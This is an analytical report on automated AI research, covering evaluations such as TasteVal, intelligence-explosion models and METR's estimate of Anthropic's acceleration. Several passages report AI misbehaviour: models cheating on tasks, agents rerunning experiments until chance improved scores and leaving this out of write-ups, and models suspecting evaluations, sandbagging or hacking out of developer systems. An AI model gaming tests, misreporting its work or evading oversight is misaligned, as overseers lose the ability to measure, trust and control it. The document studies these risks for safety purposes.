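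Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often thought it would need conceptual breakthroughs. A former company researcher attributed the difference to people inside the companies having seen one objection after another turn out to be false. A current one thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, and a PhD student said that academics who raised it risked ridicule. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers acknowledged that people who already believe in automated AI research are more likely to join the companies. Of the 25 researchers, 20 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, including some who doubted it would cause an intelligence explosion.

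The numbers are better evidence of what kinds of disagreement exist than of how common each view is, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and those who agreed to talk may have had unusual views. The interviews also took place when, according to some participants, AI could handle software tasks of an hour or two. A year later, according to Chan and colleagues, the best systems were completing AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

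## Whether human level is a point at which AI can be held

AI's abilities were still uneven in late 2026, although people on all sides of this debate speak as if AI would reach human level in everything at once. OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But when AI agents spent six days that summer on each of two research questions about AI, the experts who read the resulting papers rejected both.

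A developer that wanted to stop at human level would therefore have to decide which abilities define that level and how many expert-level AIs still count as human level. It would also have to find a way to tell when its models had reached it.

### Good at experiments, poor at open questions

A researcher has to choose a problem, design experiments and work out what the results mean. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI designs and interprets experiments when someone else has chosen the problem. They wrote eight new problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second AI wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the model's attempts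 were compared with the best human attempt at each problem.

The score is a ratio:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a result ÷ compute the AI needed to reach the same result.

The multiplier is an expert's chip time divided by the AI's, so if an expert took 40 hours and the AI took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and about every three months since then.

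This doesn't mean Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as good a researcher. Jaffe and Sherburn found no recent acceleration when they compared only the quality of the final results, so much of the new gain came from reaching a good result sooner. The average also obscures how much a model's multipliers varied between problems, often by a factor of ten or more.

TasteVal leaves much of a researcher's job untested. Jaffe and Sherburn picked the problems and made sure that a program could score each one quickly and that a single chip was enough to work on it. When they hid the scoring method for four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The human experts always had a score to work with, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who lacked one too.

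Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Every component in them had already appeared in the published literature, as had every component in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts' submissions also all followed a known recipe, combined published techniques or modified one. The problems evidently didn't require invention, so TasteVal can't show whether people are better at it than the models.

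*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to devise a new training method. Their methods were compared with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and allowing for that reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

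Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Claude Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned this, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left it out. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data but still didn't fully match it. They didn't have to think of the idea themselves, so they must have had trouble carrying it out.

Epoch AI's standard was demanding because it was a method that had worked. Many human researchers try to invent a training method and produce nothing as good.

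*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment by Narayanan's team that Salvaggio cited, in which an agent had no score to optimize. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differ from the data a model normally receives. For each question it had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and chips for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission, and gave it 2 out of 6 for one question and 1 out of 6 for the other.

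The agents did all the engineering. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Judgement let them down instead:

- One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five.
- AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims.
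- Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The human reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But the faults they described were basic. For example, the AI tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

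Opus 4.8 also had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal. So the same model came close to the best human experts when it had a fixed problem and a score to improve, but experts rejected its work outright when it had to decide what would count as an answer. Two projects are a small sample, but the contrast is hard to attribute to one model being newer than another.

Anthropic tested a skill closer to choosing a research problem. Its researchers assembled 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments and measured how often a model preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers did. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% by chance. Before Anthropic had its researchers discuss their scores and set aside the ones they were unsure of, their preferences matched those of outside colleagues only 53% of the time, so there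 is hardly a shared human level for AI to reach on this skill.

### If judgement comes last

An autonomous AI researcher needs every skill the job requires, so it arrives only when the last of them reaches human level, and by then the others will have gone further. Suppose AI needed another year to choose problems as well as a good researcher does, and TasteVal's recent trend continued. The multiplier for experiments would double four times in that year, from 2.3 to about 37. The first AI to match people at the whole of research would then need less than 3% of the compute a human expert needs for the same result.

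A trend that steep may well not last a year, and some skills are improving much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models removed about half of the avoidable error left by guessing that the previous score would repeat, and on the current trend models won't remove 90% of it until about October 2030. Skills that improve at such different rates are unlikely to reach human level together, which gives some support to the critics who called human level a narrow target.

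Abilities outside research matter too. Chan and colleagues think that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or at attacking computers long before it is superhuman in general. They see this as an advantage because it would give society more time to respond. But it is mostly a problem for a plan to hold AI at human level, which needs an AI that is good enough for alignment research and too weak to take over. If AI learns to hack early and research judgement is the last ability it gains, it might be able to break out of its developer's computers before it could do research unaided. Carlsmith expects that any AI that could take over would also be capable of expert alignment research. An AI that could seize power mainly by hacking would be a counterexample.

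A developer could instead stop before AI acquires the last skill and have people supply it. AI that ran excellent experiments on problems people had chosen would already be useful for the empirical part of alignment research. I think this is a clearer place to stop than human level, since a company can see whether its staff still choose the problems.

 

However, it might not stay available for long. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast and say the models they tested scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

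### From one expert to a workforce

Suppose AI matched the top human experts in every part of AI research, and a company ran 30,000 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. No copy would be more skilled than those experts, but together the copies would do as much thinking as 900,000 people.

Greenblatt estimates that if better software let the company's chips do what had previously taken a million times as many, the company might run 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. At the recent pace of AI progress, with hardware and software both improving, a million-fold gain takes about six years. The company would then have 30 million researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each might surpass the top human expert by three times the gap between the top and median experts. The AI Futures Project requires only twice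 that gap for a superintelligent AI researcher.

The amount of thinking would rise from the equivalent of 900,000 people to 3.6 billion, a factor of 4,000. That leaves a factor of 250, out of a total of one million, which would have gone into quality. If the developer ruled out any gain in quality, it could put the whole factor of a million into copies and have 30 billion of them, each no better than a top expert. This estimate is rough, because software that reduces the compute needed for training doesn't reduce the compute needed to run finished models by the same factor. But a limit on quality alone would not prevent most of the growth in the workforce.

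Each additional researcher adds less than the one before, and nobody knows how quickly the benefit shrinks. A middling assumption is that multiplying research labour by n makes software progress n^0.3 times as fast. Replacing each human researcher with 30 AI copies running at 30 times human speed would multiply labour by 900, making progress nearly eight times as fast. A further million-fold increase in labour would multiply that pace by 63. If the exponent were 0.15, the first increase would multiply the pace by about three and the second by about eight. A shortage of chips for experiments, or Trammell's limits on parallel work, could hold progress back well before the workforce grew that large.

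AIs would have other advantages over people of equal intelligence. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, points out that AIs don't get tired or ill and might share memories directly. A company could also copy an AI specialist as often as it liked, whereas a human team often has to wait for its one specialist. The essay guesses that these advantages might make AIs several times as productive as equally able people.

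Small differences in ability can also have large effects. A weaker programmer might plan a project with twice as many steps and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. If the task is hard enough, the weaker programmer never finishes. The essay's author therefore expects AI to go from incompetent to highly competent at a given task within a single generation of models, but to take years to master all the tasks in AI development. On that view, a developer could easily overshoot human level at any one task and still have time to stop before AI mastered the rest.

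### Measuring the level

Companies already set thresholds for AI that can improve AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* placed all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. The difficulty is measuring how close a model is to such a threshold.

METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The model cheated on some tasks, and after discarding those attempts, METR estimated 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. In full-time work, that interval runs from under two days to more than five years. METR didn't consider any of its figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

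TasteVal is more precise, but its 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. At one doubling every three months, that range spans nearly six months of progress. A developer that wanted to be sure of stopping below a given level would need at least that much margin.

A model's score also depends on how much it thinks. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% and its cost rose by 53%. The gain in the multiplier equals about six weeks of progress on the recent trend, although the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. In Anthropic's test, Claude Fable 5 agreed with researchers 48% of the time at a low effort setting and 60% at the highest. A developer that trains no new model could therefore still get better results from the one it has, by spending more on each answer or finding better ways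 to use it. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt in TasteVal, compared with $9,123 for the human experts, so the test may well understate what the model could do with an equal budget.

These difficulties would exist even if every model tried its best, but models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves when it has a chance to misbehave.

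A model with aims of its own that suspects it is being tested could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. If it expected a high score to bring restrictions, it could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer might then mistake a superhuman model for a human-level one and carry on.

The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 did either of these things, because it measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not whether it acted on this. The test was also of its conduct, not its ability. How often the model had the same suspicion during real work matters too. A model that suspected a test everywhere would have reason to behave the same way everywhere, so its test results would still be informative. A model that can tell tests from real work is the danger, and developers will find it hard to prevent this by disguising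 the tests. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they thought that concealing one from capable models was becoming infeasible.

Good tests are also slow to prepare and run. A single TasteVal attempt could last five days, and Jaffe and Sherburn first had to write the problems and recruit experts to attempt them. AISI warns that faster AI research could outpace people's ability to measure what new models can do.

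### What a developer could limit

A company knows how fast its models run and how much text they produce far more precisely than it knows how good they are. It can therefore apply limits on speed and number more easily than a limit on quality, at least if it wants to obey them.

A speed limit would mainly help people keep up with the AI's work. If one AI thought 30 times as fast as a person, someone checking its work would receive as much every working day as a person produces in six weeks. But the company could recover much of the lost research by running more copies, so it would also need to limit the total amount of research.

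Chan and colleagues' estimates of a researcher's daily output and of OpenAI's capacity can be used to convert a limit on the number of automated researchers into a limit on tokens. If OpenAI allowed itself the equivalent of 10,000 automated researchers, it would have to keep their work to 5 billion tokens a day, or 0.05% of its capacity. The other 99.95% would remain available for customers and other uses, so the limit would mean little unless the company could tell research from those uses. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better software would produce more research per token.

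Limits on use face a similar problem. A company could let its AIs work on safety and serve customers but forbid them to work on a successor. It could partly check compliance from its own accounts. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among human staff, experiments and running AI, and what fraction of research contributions comes from AI. A model can't change these figures by underperforming on a test. But the figures don't show what a piece of research is for, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. Someone would have to read what the AIs were doing, and with thousands of AIs to check, other AIs would do most of the reading. The AI Security Institute reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

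The easiest limit for a company to set itself is to start no large training runs. This doesn't require measuring the AI's level, so it would hold AI at whatever mix of abilities the last model had. The company could still look for better training methods, though. If it found many during the pause, the next model would benefit from all of them and could jump well past human level. To prevent such a jump, the company would have to limit its capabilities experiments too.

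## The mathematics of AI improving AI software

How far a developer might overshoot human level depends on how quickly AI could improve its own software. Ord notes that much recent work on this borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. In this equation, more research makes technology improve faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

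### Where the number r comes from

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how many automated researchers a company can run on a fixed set of chips. An improvement that makes the researchers smarter counts as a doubling of A if it helps research as much as having twice as many of them. Let E be the total research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β,

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) says how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) says how quickly good ideas run out. If β is 1, each doubling of A makes further improvement twice as hard.

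While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed amount of compute, better software is the only source of extra researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

Each doubling of the software now multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. It slows down if r is below 1.

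Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, has a simple example in which λ is 1. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

- If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four AIs write in four and a half months. Progress is slowing down, and r is about 0.63.
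- If the next doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs need a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and r is about 1.7. The doublings get short so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into eight months.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The difference is whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

The same number also applies to growth outside AI. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of the world's population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people grew more food and also thought of better ways to farm, so each doubling made the next one quicker.

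### How soon progress would be ten times faster

Suppose that λ is 1, so that β is 1/r and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). Let g be the growth rate at the moment AI takes over the research. Every 1% rise in A raises the growth rate by about (1 − 1/r)%, and A itself is growing at the current growth rate. It follows that one divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line:

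1 ÷ (growth rate after t years) = 1/g − (1 − 1/r) × t.

Progress is ten times faster when the left-hand side has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, which happens after

t = 0.9 ÷ [g(1 − 1/r)] years.

With r = 1.5 and g = 1.1 a year, software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in about a year. The first four doublings take roughly 6.8, 5.4, 4.3 and 3.4 months. After about 2.5 years, progress is ten times faster and the software is 1,000 times better than at the start. About three months later, the equation gives infinitely good software. That can't happen, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

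The table shows how the time changes with r and the starting growth rate. The starting rate in the last column is eight times that in the first, as it might be if a huge automated workforce suddenly sped up research.

| r | Improvement in software needed | Time if g = 1.1 | Time if g = 2.2 | Time if g = 8.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100 billion-fold | 9 years | 4.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 1.2 | 1 million-fold | 4.9 years | 2.5 years | 7 months |
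| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 2.5 years | 1.2 years | 4 months |
| 1.9 | 130-fold | 1.7 years | 10 months | 3 months |

When r is only just above 1, progress accelerates, but software must improve enormously before progress becomes ten times faster, and it might reach its limits first. In practice, an r of 1.1 is therefore closer to an r of 0.9 than to an r of 1.9, even though 0.9 is below 1.

If λ isn't 1, the formula becomes

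t = 0.9 ÷ [gλ(1 − 1/r)].

If r stays the same, a smaller λ doesn't change whether progress speeds up, but it makes any change in speed more gradual. With r = 1.5 and g = 1.1, progress takes 2.5 years to become ten times faster if λ = 1, 4.9 years if λ = 0.5, and about eight years if λ = 0.3.

### Estimating r

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all of AI research, so estimates of r come from research by people. The value of r is the number of times software doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. If research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software settles at r times that rate, so researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast a field's software has improved with how fast its research effort has grown.

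*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Its central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above the dividing line, though its lower end was close to it. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, spanned the line.

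Ho and Whitfill don't have much confidence in these figures. Counting papers in one field leaves out ideas that come from others. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a design feature that owes a lot to work in computer vision. If the researchers missing from the count grew in number more slowly than those included, the true r is higher than the estimate. The measure of progress is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field's software and had to assume that the rate was constant. Jones designed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an automated workforce might grow by several factors of ten in a few years.

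Chan and colleagues add that the estimates measure how much compute it takes to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute it takes to run each one. They also warn that compute grew rapidly over the period, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from more hardware, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make the estimates too low.

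Ho and Whitfill tried a second method on OpenAI's data from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. Compute accounted for about two thirds of research spending, so total research effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Software improved at about 1.1 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, very close to the dividing line of 1.

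These estimates describe a period when researchers had more compute every year. In a software feedback loop, the supply of compute is fixed and only research labour grows. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour contributes one third of research effort and compute two thirds, every estimate of r should be divided by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and AI progress would slow down after AI took over the research.

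This correction could be too harsh or too mild. It assumes that a shortage of chips slows research without stopping it, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two opposite results on how well labour can replace compute in experiments. The data haven't settled that question, and the evidence that r is above 1 depends heavily on it.

### Eth and Davidson's case for acceleration

Eth and Davidson get a more favourable range by combining evidence from more fields and adjusting it. Epoch AI's earlier estimates of r were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures mostly measure efficiency, but software progress also lets AI do things it couldn't do before. Eth and Davidson think this might double r, and that improvements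 after the main training run might double it again. They put r at roughly 1 to 4, or about 0.5 to 2 after allowing for a fixed supply of hardware.

They also argue that the first fully automated AI researchers would probably be far from the limits of what software can do. Like MIRI, they see no natural ceiling at human ability. Training the first automated researchers will probably also take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, so training could become much more efficient.

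Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is fairly likely but far from certain. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself.

A value of r below 1 would rule out a runaway loop, but AI could still pass human level quickly. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and automated researchers start by doubling the quality of AI software in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps similar to the total yearly improvement in leading AI systems at the time, including improvement from hardware.

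Hardware could also restart the acceleration. Davidson and colleagues think there is about a 65% chance that AI designing better chips would be enough by itself to speed up progress, and about an 80% chance that AI and robots building chips would be. In their account, the r values of the loops add, so software with an r of 0.7 would need only another 0.3 from chip design. The hardware loops are slower, so people would have longer to respond.

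### The calculation behind 17 months

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that progress would become ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation. They averaged the central estimates for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. With these values, each doubling of the software makes progress 31% faster, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

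Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues assumed that the first would take 4.5 months, in line with recent improvements in training efficiency, and rounded the number up to nine:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

The worked example above gave 2.5 years, and the difference comes entirely from the inputs. Lowering r from 1.5 to 1.39 lengthens the time to 2.9 years. Raising λ from 1 to 1.40 then shortens it to 2.1 years. Finally, a first doubling of 4.5 months, which corresponds to a starting growth rate of about 1.6 a year instead of 1.1, shortens it to 1.4 years, or 17 months.

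The value of λ is the hardest of these to defend. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though extra researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, and hope the ratio between them is more reliable. With the same ratio and starting pace, setting λ to 1 gives two years, and setting it to 0.6 gives 3.3 years.

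Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out shortages of compute and data. If Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute is right, r falls to about 0.46 and progress never becomes ten times faster. But Chan and colleagues also start from today's pace, and a company that had just gained millions of automated researchers might start much faster. If its initial pace were eight times today's, progress would take about two months to become another ten times faster. Reasonable changes to the inputs can turn the 17 months into two months, several years or never, so the figure is best read as an illustration of what r above 1 could mean.

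### Simulating the loop until it runs out

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden tried to allow for this uncertainty by simulating the loop many times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges they considered plausible. The simulations start when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute then stays fixed, and nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe.

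| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Speed gained from extra labour (exponent) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The exponent in the third row has the same role as λ, but Davidson and Houlden have already reduced both that exponent and r to allow for scarce compute.

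They reached their middle value for r, 1.2, in several steps. They started with 1.4, from image recognition, doubled it because better training also makes AI more capable, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware had made possible. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 for the easy ideas that people and weaker AI would have used up before full automation. Each step is reasonable, but the adjustments are so large that a different judgement at any step could have put the estimate below 1.

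In the simulations, each doubling of software lowers r by a fixed amount, until r reaches zero at the limit and progress stops. To estimate the limit, Davidson and Houlden compared AI with the brain. They assumed that training the first fully automated researchers would take about 10^28 basic calculations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Matching the brain would therefore make training 10,000 times more efficient, give or take a factor of 100. They thought software could eventually improve on the brain by another factor of 10,000 to 10 billion, because a person doesn't live long enough to learn all that the brain could hold, spends much of life on irrelevant things, and can't copy what a colleague knows.

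These guesses add up to between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements. Davidson and Houlden call this a massive uncertainty and note that the total is far larger than any efficiency gain on record. The best example they cite is a hundredfold gain over three years in training a model like GPT-2.

Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They put the chances of compressing the same amounts into four months at about 40% and 10%. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, with both hardware and software improving. They attribute half of that pace to software, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its usual progress to match three years of overall progress.

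The 60% result depends at least as much on the initial speed-up as on r. Software progress has to average at least six times its usual pace to produce three years of progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up already gives a 60% chance that software progress is more than six times as fast before any acceleration. They based the range partly on the guesses of five researchers, who expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times faster. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold speed-up in software progress, but they set the middle of their range lower because earlier AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

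Fitting ten years of progress into one is harder, because the limits have to be more than ten years of progress away and r has to stay high until software gets close to them. Fitting thirty years into one would require either a 10^30-fold improvement or a new kind of AI. Davidson and Houlden think a new kind of AI is more likely, but their simulations don't include it. A discovery like the one Byrnes expects could therefore make the interval much shorter than in any of their simulations.

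The limits have a large effect even when every input is at its middle value. In that case, the equations give three years of progress in about seven months and four years of progress in under eleven months, but six years of progress takes almost two and a half years. Progress speeds up slightly at first, then slows down once r falls below 1.

Greenblatt estimates that six years of progress would take AI 1.5 times as far above the top human expert as the AI Futures Project's threshold for a superintelligent AI researcher. If ability rose steadily with progress, AI would reach that threshold after about four years' worth of progress, which would take less than eleven months in this middle case. That is roughly how long a company would have if it never slowed down, and growth in compute would shorten the time.

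Davidson and Houlden also tested two versions of the simulation that are closer to how companies work. In one, some of the software progress goes into shortening training runs, which hardly changed the results. In the other, AI takes over research gradually. The chance of three years' progress in one year stayed at about 60%, but the chance of ten years' progress rose to about 30%, mainly because this version used higher values for r and more distant limits.

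### What Ord disputes

Ord objects to the equation itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that Jones's equation allows nothing between steady growth and a sudden rise to infinity, because it makes the speed of progress depend on a fixed power of A.

Suppose instead that the growth rate of A is proportional to the logarithm of A, perhaps because each researcher benefits a little from having more colleagues. Progress then accelerates forever, but A is finite on every date. This behaviour is unusual, but it becomes normal once the equation includes the time that each round of improvement takes.

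Hardly anyone who uses these models believes in infinite software, so the dispute may seem academic. But it affects what should happen before the limits of software come into play. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, progress accelerates for as long as r is above 1. Ord thinks that it could plausibly stop accelerating earlier, in this order:

1. People do the research, and AI improves at a steady rate.
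2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round of improvement, so progress accelerates.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and progress settles at a much faster but steady rate.
4. Software approaches its limits, and progress slows to a halt.

This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' result, since a tenfold speed-up is finite. But that result requires software to become twice as good about every two weeks, ten times the recent pace. If a round of improvement still took three months, each round would have to make the software about 100 times better.

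Ord also doubts that measurements could show in advance whether an explosion was coming. Whether growth eventually becomes infinite depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course, which data from one period can't establish. An r above 1 today is some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but r could rise or fall next year. When r is close to 1, a small error in measuring it can reverse the forecast. Ord suggests that companies report how long each round of improvement takes, because a minimum length for each round would limit how explosive the loop could be.

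AI progress could also be accelerating on one reasonable scale and steady on another. For example, chess programs have gained Elo points at a steady rate, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

Most versions of Jones's equation measure efficiency instead of intelligence, which is hard to measure, so they describe a growing number of researchers rather than increasingly intelligent ones. Ord suggests treating these versions as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter whenever that helped more. But even with unlimited compute, today's kinds of AI might remain poor at tasks whose results nobody can score automatically, so an explosion in efficiency could end with AI that is still no better than people at some kinds of thinking.

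Ord is still not confident that the loop would be safe. If automation made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, the field would make a decade's worth of progress every year. That would be dangerous even if r never rose above 1.

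## How much AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026

In autumn 2026, METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Within days, some forecasters argued that AI could take over all AI research in 2027 and that superintelligence might follow soon afterwards.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

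METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR's staff worked only from records and interviews and didn't try Anthropic's unreleased models themselves.

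METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR looked at how quickly this number rose from one Anthropic model to the next, counting unreleased models from the day most employees could use them. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

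Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the newest internal models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models also rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate, which someone could have argued from the public models alone.

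Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. A speed-up of 1.9 adds almost eleven months of progress to each year, while 1.4 adds about five. METR's overall estimate was "around twice", but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks, because the link between test scores and broader ability is uncertain and Anthropic's models were close to full marks on more and more of the tests.

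A faster rise in the index doesn't by itself show that AI is doing research, so METR needed other evidence to attribute the new speed-up to AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on the original index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI wrote very little of the leading companies' code. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

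METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had contributed in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. AI still couldn't by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers had seen "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It did this to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team had received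 and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

There are some reasons to trust the result anyway. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't confirming its own prediction. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Anthropic's private estimates were also close to METR's. In a document published in August, the company said AI had sped up its research a lot, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but called a speed-up above 2 plausible. Using figures in that document, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

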